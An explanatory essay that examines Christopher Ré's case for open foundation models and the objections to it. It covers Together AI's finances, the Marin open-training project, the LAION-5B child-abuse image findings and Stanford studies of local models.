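# Christopher Ré's case for open foundation models and the responses to it

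## Who is Christopher Ré, and what is an open foundation model?

Christopher Ré is a computer scientist at Stanford University and a co-founder of Together AI, a company that sells access to open AI models. In blog posts and talks, mostly from 2023, he argued that open models, open data and cheaper computing would let many people build AI and would prevent a few companies from controlling it. The main objection is that once a developer releases a model, anyone can misuse it and nobody can take it back.

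### Foundation models and their weights

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ré's early examples were GPT-3, which writes text, and the image generators Dall-E and Stable Diffusion. Before such models, teams usually built a separate system for each task, such as sorting email or reading X-rays. A foundation model can often do a new task after a short written instruction.

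What the model learns in training is stored in a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. The weights are then saved as files, and much of the argument about openness is over who gets them. Anyone who has the files can run the model to get answers (inference) or train it a little further to change how it behaves (fine-tuning).

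Outsiders use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable models, by sending requests to the owner's service and getting answers back. The owner can cut off access, and so can a government with power over the owner. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) recounts how a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, offline.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the two strongest open-weight models in August 2026. No order can recall the copies of K3 that people already have, which some people see as a large part of its appeal and others as a large part of its danger.

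People who can download a model can't necessarily run it at home, though. K3 has more than two trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. So most people who want to use a model of that size will pay a company with a data center, such as Together AI, to run it for them.

A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, are the usual example. An episode summary in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about latent* ranks OLMo 2 ahead of Nous Hermes and Nvidia's Nemotron in a comparison that includes training code and licensing.

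Material beyond the weights matters mostly to people who want to study or rebuild a model. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls releasing weights without data "open distribution". He argues that a researcher with only the weights can observe the finished system from outside but can't trace how the training data shaped its cultural assumptions. HAI's standard for openness includes the code, the tooling and either the data or a description of the data detailed enough to audit.

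Companies use the terms more loosely. Together calls its business "open-source AI", but the models it names alongside that phrase include Kimi, which is open-weight. Together needs weights it can download and run, and has much less need for training data. A company can therefore have a strong commercial interest in open weights and only a weak one in full openness.

### Ré's research

Ré leads Hazy Research, a Stanford group that works on machine learning and the hardware and software it runs on. He came to machine learning from databases. In the abstract of a November 2023 talk, *Some Building Blocks for Foundation Model Systems*, he wrote that he was drawn to foundation models because they greatly improved data systems he had spent a decade trying to build.

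That background shows in data-centric AI, the idea he promoted before foundation models became dominant. The idea is to improve a system mainly by improving its data, with less attention to the model's design. Its best-known product is Snorkel. Many machine learning systems of the 2010s learned from examples that people had labeled by hand, which was slow and expensive. Snorkel's users write rules instead. A chemist looking for reactions in journal abstracts might write a rule that flags any sentence with the word "yields" between two chemical names. Such rules are often wrong and often contradict each other. Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is, without a set of correct answers to check against, and combines their outputs into labels for training a model.

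Snorkel worked fairly well. Alexander Ratner, Ré and others tested it in a user study with subject experts, described in a 2017 paper whose abstract appears in Stanford University's faculty profile *Christopher Re*. The experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and the models' predictive performance averaged 45.5% higher than after seven hours of hand labeling. On other datasets, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance achieved with large hand-curated training sets. Results from a real chemistry project were more mixed. On one test collection, 84% of the reactions that the Snorkel-based system reported were correct, but it found only 41% of those present.

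FlashAttention, the group's most widely used contribution to foundation models, makes them faster. Most of these models are transformers, which compare each piece of their input with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. The chips that do this work have a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and ordinary software wasted time moving the table of comparisons between them. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory and gets the same result sooner. In *How Foundation Models Changed our Work*, Ré credits his student Tri Dao with leading the project and traces its approach to classical database ideas. By November 2022, when the post appeared, Microsoft and Nvidia were using the software in industry speed tests.

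A faster way to run transformers helps everyone who runs them, including companies that sell closed models, so greater efficiency doesn't necessarily favor openness.

RedPajama is a public dataset for training language models. Open-weight releases usually leave out their training data. RedPajama is more Together's work than Ré's own. Ce Zhang, Together's chief technology officer, presented it in a talk in AI Council's *Technical Talks* and described it as an attempt to treat data quality in a modular way.

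### The companies

Together AI's staff page, *Building the AI Native Cloud*, lists Ré as one of five founders. The others are Zhang, Dao, chief executive Vipul Ved Prakash and Percy Liang, another Stanford professor. They started the company in 2022.

Prakash (2023) set out the reasons in *Together’s $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform*, a May 2023 post announcing the first $20 million of investment. Prakash recalled that when the founders got together, they could see foundation models becoming concentrated in a few corporations, because training one took a hugely expensive cluster of chips. The open research community, which had led the field for decades, had little say in what came next. Prakash thought that "open and decentralized alternatives to closed systems" would be important, and possibly critical for business and society. Prakash wrote the post on behalf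 of the founders as a group, and Ré presumably agreed with it.

The proposed remedy for the high price of one giant cluster was to spread the work over many cheaper machines. Zhang's team had already shown, in research that Ré described in his 2022 post, that it could fine-tune foundation models over slow networks, even between continents. But the result did not show that a model could be trained from scratch this way, which is a much bigger job.

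Together raised $800 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $8.3 billion, including the new money, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. Investors had valued the company at roughly $3 billion in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C*. Together reports more than $1 billion in annual bookings.

Most of Together AI's sales pitch is now about cost. In *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), the company warns that the bill for a closed model can look manageable in a prototype and become unsustainable once a product has many users. It says businesses that build with open models routinely pay between a sixth and a twentieth as much for equal or better performance. The only customer for which it gives a figure, the customer-support company Decagon, cut its costs sixfold,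 the smallest saving in that range. The company still raises the older concern about control by "a handful of companies" in its opening paragraph. In 2023 Prakash wanted to help create open models that would beat closed ones, but other developers made all the open models that the company praises in 2026 (DeepSeek, Nemotron, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM).

Ré also co-founded SambaNova, which makes chips for running AI models. His biography at Stanford Data Science lists this role and describes the company as based partly on his research. SambaNova reached a valuation of $11 billion in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*). Ré also co-founded Snorkel AI, which grew out of the labeling research, and a venture firm called Factory. A fund named Factory, presumably the same one, was among Together's first investors. Ré's home page at Stanford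 University links to a public list of the companies he advises or invests in.

### The charge of self-interest

So Ré stands to make money from the open models he argues for. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026), a computer scientist at Cornell, complains that self-interest "from all sides" has taken over the debate and that the participants keep it shallow because the complications don't suit them. Open models threaten the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains if many firms train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Academics need open models for their research, and Artzi includes himself. He also discloses that he works at Google DeepMind and deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion.

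Artzi mentions neither Ré nor Together, but the description fits Ré closely. He is an academic who co-founded a company that earns more when customers choose open models, and the point about Nvidia applies to any firm that sells AI chips, including SambaNova. His work on data-centric AI is older than Together, but his three 2023 posts on open AI all came after he co-founded the company, so they don't show that his support for open models predates it. Prakash says the belief came first and the company followed, which may well be right but is also what one would expect a founder to say.

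I think most readers would agree that Ré's financial interests shouldn't count very much against his argument, once they separate the claims they can check from the ones they have to take on trust. Whether cheaper computing lets more people build AI doesn't depend on what he owns. But some skepticism is sensible when a company announces a saving of six to twenty times from a service it sells, and when companies that sell closed models describe the dangers of open ones.

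Financial interests are also a poor guide to the positions people and companies take. OpenAI and Google both sell closed models, yet both signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July 2026 industry letter in favor of open weights, alongside Together and SambaNova. Ré's own ties are mixed. An undated page, GV's *Chris Re*, lists him as an adviser to GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. Some of his recent research also promotes models small enough to run on a laptop, and nobody pays Together for questions those models answer.

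Artzi's more damaging point is that somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity needed to train a model, and it takes a great deal of both. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time because the main cost is their labor. If open developers rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, then the makers of closed models are paying part of the cost. Artzi adds that Chinese industrial policy is probably behind the rise of that country's open-model labs, but admits that outsiders can only guess how much state support they get. Neither point depends on anyone's motives, and both complicate the comparison between AI and volunteer-built software such as the Linux operating system, which Ré made in the title of a January 2023 post.

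### What Ré has written

The core of his public case is three posts published on his group's blog between January and April 2023: "AI's Linux Moment", "Is AI Rare or Everywhere?" and "In The ChatGPT Era, Your Data is More Valuable Than Ever". His talks from the period can contain little of that case. For example, the abstract of the November 2023 talk covers memory access and new model designs but contains no argument for openness.

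Most of the relevant writing after that has several authors, though Ré published "The Great American AI Race" alone in March 2025. That November he was the last of fifteen authors on *Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much useful work AI models do for the energy they consume. Two of the fifteen worked at Together. Later that month he and three co-authors published a policy essay, *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States to send everyday questions to open models on people's own laptops and phones, and to save the data centers for hard ones. They propose tax breaks for companies that move work onto users' devices, and incentives for American labs to develop open models.

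They also want to keep American export controls on advanced chips, so that China stays short of computing power. The rival in the 2025 essay is China, whereas the worry in 2023 was that a few corporations would control AI. Open models are now partly a way to spread American technology abroad. Preventing corporate control and competing with China are compatible aims, but someone who wants as many people as possible to build AI, wherever they live, would have trouble with the second.

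A search found no interviews with Ré or talks by him from 2024 to 2026. The closest source is Foundation Capital's podcast *Maximizing intelligence per watt*, which features his co-authors Avanika Narayan and Jon Saad-Falcon but not Ré. They argue that smaller open-weight models can already handle many of the tasks people now send to the largest ones.

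## Why does Ré think AI should be built in the open?

Ré set out a version of his case in *AI's Linux Moment*, a January 2023 blog post. The post makes an argument, but its tone is lighthearted. Ré calls it a "wildly optimistic take" and tells readers in a postscript not to take anything he says too seriously.

### The Linux analogy

Programmers around the world wrote Linux together and gave it away. Ré says early free software looked amateurish but came to dominate a huge number of uses, even though Microsoft kept making products people wanted. He admits this account may be too rosy. He credits permissive licenses, which let a wider range of people help build important tools and let more people use them.

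Ré used the term "Linux moment" to describe small independent groups starting to release finished models and datasets that other people would build on for a long time. AI researchers had already been sharing code for years. Ré's examples include Stable Diffusion, the language model GPT-J, and LAION-5B, an index of billions of captioned web images that the nonprofit LAION compiled.

Data-centric AI also gave him a reason to expect a bigger and more varied community than Linux had. Contributing to Linux took a narrow set of programming skills, whereas much of the work in AI is choosing and refining data. Most people find it easier to express their ideas through data than through code. A nurse who can't program, for example, can still tell a good answer about medication from a dangerous one.

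The evidence since then is mixed. Some of the best comes from Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024 to develop models entirely in public. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team gathered 152 open datasets containing about 25 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the tokens came from a handful of labs. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use, so refining data at this level takes computing power as well as judgment.

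A small dataset from specialists may be worth more than its share of the total, but specialist data is scarce too. Developers fine-tune a model partly by rewarding good answers. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that very little high-quality data for this training is public, and that other new labs buy private datasets from brokers. Ré seems to have been right that data lets more people take part in building AI. But so far, a few labs have supplied most of the data by volume, and companies keep much of the specialist data private.

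### Why many models and not one?

Ré gave two reasons to expect many models rather than a single one that could do all economically valuable work. He acknowledged that OpenAI, Google or someone else might build such a model, which he thought would be "kind of awesome".

One reason Ré gives is that groups will want AI with their own values. Doctors, lawyers and biologists each have professional norms, and he expected each field to work out for itself how its models should behave. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. This example supports Ré's point about values, but it complicates the case for open data, because the communities' values include keeping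 control of their data.

Groups can also get some of what they want from a closed model by giving it instructions, or by fine-tuning it where the owner allows that, but the owner can still overrule them. So the argument from values is strongest for people whose wishes the owner won't serve, either because doing so is unprofitable or because the owner disapproves.

Ré's other reason is that companies hold far more data than the public web contains, and this data reflects how their businesses work. He guessed that they wouldn't contribute it to one widely available model and that many would build their own tools. He compared this to data management, where open source began to dominate even though big companies make professional products.

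The premise is plausible, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. A company can refuse to pool its data and still rent a closed model under a contract that keeps the data private. A company that trains a model on its private records also has good reason to keep that model private. The argument therefore implies that there will be many models, a lot of them closed, perhaps built on a few open ones. Ré may have been content with that, since he wanted companies to have something open to build on.

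### Moats and PyTorch

In a May 2023 post for Hazy Research, Ré responded to a leaked Google draft which argued that the company had no moat, or advantage that would protect it from competitors. He agreed in part, writing that the big companies' technical moats were eroding and that people may have overstated them to begin with. Outside groups were already reproducing such models with help from RedPajama and FlashAttention. But he wrote that moats based on business and resources "aren't going anywhere". Ré used ChatGPT regularly, yet he knew few people who used Microsoft's Bing for search. He concluded that having the model matters less than being able to "deliver the value people want".

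This is probably the most perceptive point in either post, but it raises a problem for the January post, in which he hoped for AI that was "not just influenced by a few big players". If delivery is what counts and the business moats are still there, the same few players could stay in charge even when models are free.

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had outrun its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in the article that releasing the weights lets Moonshot use "extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". This gives customers a choice of suppliers, which is a real gain over a closed model, though the suppliers are still companies with a lot of chips.

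Ré's main example of openness beating a rich company is PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. Its rival, Google's TensorFlow, looked unbeatable when it came out, and Ré rewrote much of his code to use it, but researchers later moved to PyTorch. He thinks PyTorch won because it was open, it made researchers productive, and its developers listened to them. He also tells a story about DAWNBench, a benchmark that his side released. He understood that Google was shocked not to win it solidly. Google had entered with its own software, models and chips, so it had to be excellent at everything, while its rivals, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, could divide the work.

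The PyTorch example doesn't fully support Ré's argument, because TensorFlow was also open source and PyTorch came from Meta, a large company. It's good evidence that a project does better when its developers listen to users, and that several large companies can beat one. But it provides little evidence about whether a small group with an open model can beat a large company with a closed one.

His objection to the claim that Google developed AI is more convincing. The paper that introduced the transformer was titled "Attention is all you need", and Ré points out that researchers already knew about attention from university labs. In *The World Is Something We Make*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) makes this argument at greater length, tracing the link between shared datasets, public competition and progress back to digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. Both are persuasive about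 how the field developed. But closed models hold the top four places in Mozilla's chart of the leading models in September 2026, so a lab with enough money can evidently stop sharing and stay ahead, at least for a while.

### Who pays for the training?

Artzi's point about the cost of hardware and electricity is the most serious objection to the Linux comparison. Ré partly anticipated it. In January 2023, he wrote that AI is "more than the code used to train models" and named the computing-heavy training process as one of the other parts. But he responded mostly with hope: "I want to believe that the same principles should still apply!" For computing power, he pointed to donations from Stability AI, to governments, and to Together's plan to let people contribute scattered hardware.

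Marin's history gives a more concrete answer. Its first model, with 8 billion weights, was trained on chips that Google lent for free, and it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. The next model was four times larger, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days "just one person" kept the training going. That sounds a lot like early Linux, but Hall (2026) gives a less romantic account in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. The team used spare chips that could be taken away at any moment, the training became unstable, and the model "somehow limped across the finish line". Hall concluded that one employee with borrowed equipment had gone about as far as possible.

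Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit, and grew from one full-time worker to ten. Its latest model has 535 billion weights and finished its main training on November 5, 2026. The run used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena says computing on this scale is beyond most academic labs, nonprofits and even commercial labs.

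Ten people can build a large model in public, provided that a very wealthy donor pays for the hardware. Marin's two main donors so far are a company that designs AI chips and the family foundation of a man who runs another such company. Their funding needn't corrupt the work, and anyone can check Marin's code and data. But it means that a few wealthy donors decide whether the next model gets built.

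Open-source software has long relied on big companies. Ré himself credits Meta, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft in his list of the free tools that make AI accessible. When a sponsor leaves, volunteers with ordinary computers can keep repairing a program. They can also keep using an old AI model, but they can't train its successor.

Companies may also release weights because they can make money from doing so. Chan says that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 even when other firms host it. This revenue is a more dependable source of funding than charity for as long as the company sees a benefit in releasing weights, but it gives developers little reason to publish their training data.

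### What can outsiders check?

In the January post, Ré makes a modest version of the common argument that open AI is safer or more trustworthy because outsiders can examine it. He was proud of his part in HELM, a public benchmark that puts many language models through the same tests, and he presented it as a way to find out how far behind open models were. When the work began, people would ask him "what open source models?", and by January 2023 there were 15. HELM measures how models behave, which testers can also do with a closed model if its owner lets them send it questions.

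His company, Together AI, went further, inviting customers on an undated page to "inspect how models are trained and what data is used". Jamie de Guerre, a Together executive, told VentureBeat in 2023 that organizations could "fully inspect, understand and customize" open-source models, and specified models trained on open datasets. That condition matters because when Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, it found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Together's customers can download and alter Kimi, but they can't inspect what Moonshot trained it on.

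People who have only a model's weights can't check whether its training data included a benchmark's questions and answers. If it did, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, which limits how much a benchmark such as HELM can establish about an open-weight model. Marin's team searches its training data for any run of 13 words that also appears in a benchmark and removes every document with a match. In the recent collection, this removed 13.66 billion tokens. The sources and processing code are public, so a skeptic can repeat the search.

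Finished weights also reveal little about what went wrong during training. Dial describes an error in Marin's preparatory runs that made an important group of weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten. The team found it by checking plots by hand and then fixed the calculation. Marin publishes such problems along with its code and training logs, and announces in advance how well it expects a large model to perform. Two earlier runs ended within 1% of their targets for prediction error.

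In the Stanford HAI article, James Landay bases his case for full openness on this kind of access. He adds that researchers need it to audit how fairly the data represents different populations and to test new designs at a realistic scale. Downloadable weights let people run a model, he says, but don't show whether anyone should trust it. If "open" only means downloadable, he expects the "same concentration of power, different flag". Landay, who works at a university, wants universities to take the lead in building fully open models. Most of them would need a donor like Marin's.

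It's less clear how much good the extra scrutiny does. When Marin's second model became unstable, people following along gave plenty of advice, according to Marin's own account on its website. Some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the problem looked acceptable. The team carried on for a while and later had to change the model's design. Quality also suffers. Feuer puts Snowball, a smaller model that Marin released in October 2026, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A researcher may be happy to accept that gap, but a business probably won't.

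### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a harder test of openness, partly because Ré admired it so much. He wrote that he was "in awe" of the group behind it. The dataset has more than 5.8 billion entries, and LAION (2023) stressed that these contain only links to images on the public web, not the images themselves. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion.

Around September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching it for images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had become suspicious after seeing keywords in the captions. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the person who raised the alarm hadn't been able to get anyone to act.

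The search had to work without anyone at Stanford viewing the images. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Thiel started with links that LAION's own filter had marked as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that turns each image into a kind of fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can view such material and confirm it. Thiel also looked for entries that closely resembled the ones already found (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). Together, the methods found many previously unknown candidates, which outside organizations later verified.

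The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outsiders validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers searched more than 32 million entries and thought 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and released a cleaned version the following August. To clean it, LAION (2024) compared its entries with fingerprints from Thiel and from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada, whose lists held about 16 million items. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But that limit covers only images that somebody had already catalogued, so the true number could be higher.

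Openness helped with the discovery because one outsider could read the captions and another could scan the links, which outsiders can't do with a closed lab's private training data. Human Rights Watch later sent LAION 399 links that might expose private information about children, and LAION removed those as well. Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset, so its study can't show whether private collections are cleaner or worse.

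However, the scrutiny came late, since the material was already in the dataset when Ré praised it, eleven months before the study appeared. One person Fortune quoted had the impression that "AI enthusiasts" without much experience of safety measures had built the dataset. That is a reason for caution about Ré's argument about data, because the low barrier to entry he celebrated also let people assemble billions of links without the expertise to screen them. LAION did use filters, but it now says that filters alone aren't reliable enough and that anyone building such a dataset should work with child-protection groups.

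Withdrawing the dataset couldn't undo its release, either. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean, or to stop from spreading, when no central authority hosts the data. LAION asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it, and eight months later it was still urging labs to stop using the old version. Anyone who kept a copy could find the bad links by comparing it with LAION's new release. That release leaves out tens of millions of entries so that the few illegal ones don't stand out. These steps don't change models already trained on the old data, and Thiel's report makes separate recommendations for altering those models.

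LAION still defends open datasets, arguing that anyone can inspect and improve them. It also complains that it learned of the study from a journalist one day before publication. LAION says Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, and that an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner. The cleaned dataset is free, but people who want it must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions on its use.

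## Has cheaper computing given more people access to capable AI?

In early 2023 Ré hoped that donors, governments and owners of scattered machines would supply the computing that open AI needed. That December, he spent most of his talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, *Systems for Foundation Models, and Foundation Models for Systems*, on building models efficiently so that they need less computing. He covered new designs whose computation grows more slowly than a transformer's as the text gets longer. He also discussed what he calls "death by a thousand cuts" problems, in which each task looks easy but there are too many kinds of task to handle one by one.

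Staff from Determined AI, which makes software for training models, came away with the message that people don't need GPT-4 for everything and can get a lot from smaller models or from fine-tuning open ones. This wording comes from their blog post, *NeurIPS 2023* (2023), not from Ré. Neither the post nor Ré's abstract contains a claim that computing was becoming easier to get. Ré's group has since tested the message about smaller models in three projects.

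### Sharing a job between two models

Companies that sell closed models charge by the token, so long documents are expensive to process. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tried to cut this cost by having a local model, which runs on the user's own device, read the documents. Ré was the last author, and one of his co-authors worked at Together.

In the simple version, a small local model reads the document and exchanges messages about it with GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI that never sees the document. Cloud fees fell by a factor of 30.4, but the pair kept only 87% of GPT-4o's accuracy. The small model performed worse when GPT-4o gave it several instructions at once or when the text was long. Splitting instructions into separate requests improved its performance by 56 points in one experiment.

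The better version avoids both problems. Still without seeing the document, GPT-4o writes a short program that cuts the text into pieces and attaches one simple instruction to each. For a question about a company's finances, the instruction might be to find the total revenue for 2015, or to abstain if it isn't there. The local model works through the pieces in parallel and sends back only the useful answers. GPT-4o then combines them or starts another round. This kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy and cut the fees by a factor of 5.7.

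A job that costs $100 in cloud fees with GPT-4o alone would cost about $17.50 with the better pairing of GPT-4o and a local model, or $3.30 with the simple pairing. On questions about financial reports, health records and scientific papers, GPT-4o alone averaged 72.4% correct, the better pairing 70.9%, the simple pairing 63.0%, and the local model alone 44.4%. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, a later retrospective by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, puts the simple pairing at 87.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy, but the 87% originally reported fits these results.

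The savings include only cloud fees, because Narayan and colleagues treated the user's computer and electricity as free. They estimate that sharing the work can take up to five times as long in the cases they analyzed. On the financial reports, software that searches for relevant passages and sends them to GPT-4o gave a similar balance of cost and quality, though it did worse at summarizing novels.

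Minions also used a closed model, GPT-4o, to direct the local one. A closed model may not be essential, because accuracy stayed within seven percentage points when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. But the local half of the system depends on open-weight releases too. The researchers estimated that the method couldn't have come within 12% of the best model's performance before July 2024, when Meta released a good enough small model.

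### How much can a local model do alone?

*Intelligence Per Watt*, the November 2025 study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. Roughly half were messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning questions. Intelligence per watt is a model's average accuracy divided by the average power, in watts, that the chip draws while answering.

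The best local setup of 2023 answered 23.2% of the questions successfully. Its published efficiency score implies that it drew about 293 watts, or 0.079 percentage points of accuracy per watt. The best setup of 2025 answered 71.3% on about 171 watts, or 0.42 points per watt. Accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and power fell by a factor of 1.7, which together give the 5.3-fold gain in accuracy per watt that the researchers report. They credit the rise in accuracy to better models and the drop in power to better hardware.

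However, some of the gain credited to models was possible only because people could buy computers with much more memory. The 2023 model, Mixtral 8x7B, could fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas the 2025 model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ran on an Apple machine with 128 gigabytes.

The rise from 23.2% to 71.3% is in the success rate of the best single local model of each year. A model succeeded if it correctly answered a question with a known answer, or if an AI judge thought its reply to a chat message was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The study's better-known figure, 88.7%, is the share of questions that at least one of the 20-odd local models could answer.

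A user would need to know in advance which model to ask to get the full 88.7%, and the figure is partly a result of so many models trying each question. On one test with ten options per question, at least one of twenty models guessing at random would be right about 88% of the time. Real models don't guess at random, and most of the questions weren't multiple choice, but the researchers themselves say that selecting the best model for each question explains why their local models as a group beat three leading closed models on some tests. The share of reasoning questions that at least one local model could solve is 88.3% in the main text but 63.0% in an appendix, which may count fewer models. For someone with one computer and one model, 71.3% is a more useful number than 88.7%.

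Each of these questions took a single reply, but much of the demand now is for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In a small extra test, the best local model completed 37.5% of tasks on a computer's command line and answered 14.2% of research questions that required tools. The same model did only about two points better in a data center, so the weakness was mostly in the model rather than the local hardware. In their retrospective, Saad-Falcon and Narayan say that local models have little room left to improve on chat and simple lookups, but that cloud models are still better at coding and browsing the web.

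The third project, *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), was about agents, and Ré was its second-to-last author. The team started with two popular personal assistants that send nearly every request to a closed model. When they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on two tests. Much of the loss came from instructions, tool descriptions and settings that people had written with Claude in mind. When the team rewrote those without changing the small model, the loss shrank to between 6 and 17 points.

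The project's headline average gap of 3.2 points was measured with a much bigger model, Qwen3.5-122B, which averaged 80.3% over eight tests, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The abstract attributes the narrow gap to an automatic tuning method, but Qwen3.5-122B reached this score without it. The researchers also warn that five runs per test give little precision for differences under five points.

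The tuning method helped smaller models a great deal. A closed model reads records of the local system's failures and proposes changes, and the system keeps those that improve results on set-aside examples. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score from 67.4% to 82.3%, a strong result for a model that runs on a $599 graphics card. However, the team tuned it separately for each test, took the best result from three closed teacher models, and drew some of the set-aside examples from the same benchmarks. A personal AI assistant has to handle all of these jobs at once, so it would probably do worse.

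It also means the small model got much of its improvement from Claude, GPT and Gemini. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that the companies behind these models restrict, in various ways, the use of outputs to train competitors. Users can choose a larger local model as the teacher, but the main experiments didn't test how well that works.

### Is it cheaper to run AI at home?

The OpenJarvis team reports that local models cut the fee per question by a factor of about 800, from 0.9 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 to roughly a thousandth of a cent. As with Minions, this excludes the price of the computer. A Mac Studio able to run Qwen3.5-122B cost $3,499 in April 2026. At 0.9 cents a question, a buyer would have to ask about 389,000 questions to save that much, which would take more than ten years at 100 questions a day, even with free electricity.

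A $999 Mac Mini running the 9-billion-weight model would pay for itself in about three years on the same terms. But it took a minute and a half to process a 32,000-token prompt and then generated fewer than ten tokens a second. The financial case is much stronger for people who already own a suitable computer, or for heavy users, some of whom spend thousands of dollars a year on cloud assistants. For everyone else, the main advantages of a local model are probably privacy and offline use.

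The energy-saving argument is also weaker than "intelligence per watt" suggests, because the measure ignores how long an answer takes. An iPhone scored about seven times higher per watt than an Apple M4 Max desktop running the same small model. But the iPhone took 37 seconds per question and the desktop took 3.5, so the iPhone achieved only about twice as much accuracy per unit of energy. When the researchers ran identical models on the desktop and on Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip, the B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy. Data centers can also answer many people at once, and handling 64 questions together made the B200 another 11 to 20 times more efficient.

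Even so, Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated that combining small and large models could save a lot of energy and money. They simulated a day of 80 million questions, with a program called a router sending each one to either a small model on a desktop or a large model in a data center. When the router chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending every question to the large model. The simulation sends all misrouted questions to the large model, so it assumes that the system never returns a small model's wrong answer.

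The researchers say most of that saving comes from using smaller models rather than from where they run. A cloud company could run the same small models on its own more efficient chips and keep the savings. Ré's group has good evidence that many questions don't need an enormous model, but that doesn't show the computing will move into people's homes.

### Has control over AI become less concentrated?

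More people can now use a capable model without its maker's permission. A single powerful desktop can do much more than it could in 2023, which is broadly what Ré predicted about smaller models.

Cheaper inference helps people much less if they want to build a model from scratch. The best local models in the study came from Mistral in 2023, Meta in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025, and the best in OpenJarvis came from Alibaba. Each company paid for the training and chose to release the weights. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but keep their most capable systems for their own services. Users can't require these companies to release their next models, and an old model loses much of its value if closed models keep improving.

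The gap has narrowed, however. In May 2026, Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the leading open-weight families 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models on personal assistant tasks. That estimate covers models that run on consumer hardware. Much larger open-weight models can come closer to the best closed models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest example. When it appeared in July 2026, it generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on benchmarks, but it scored below Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did especially well at web search and business tasks, so open-weight models of this size are no longer especially weak at browsing.

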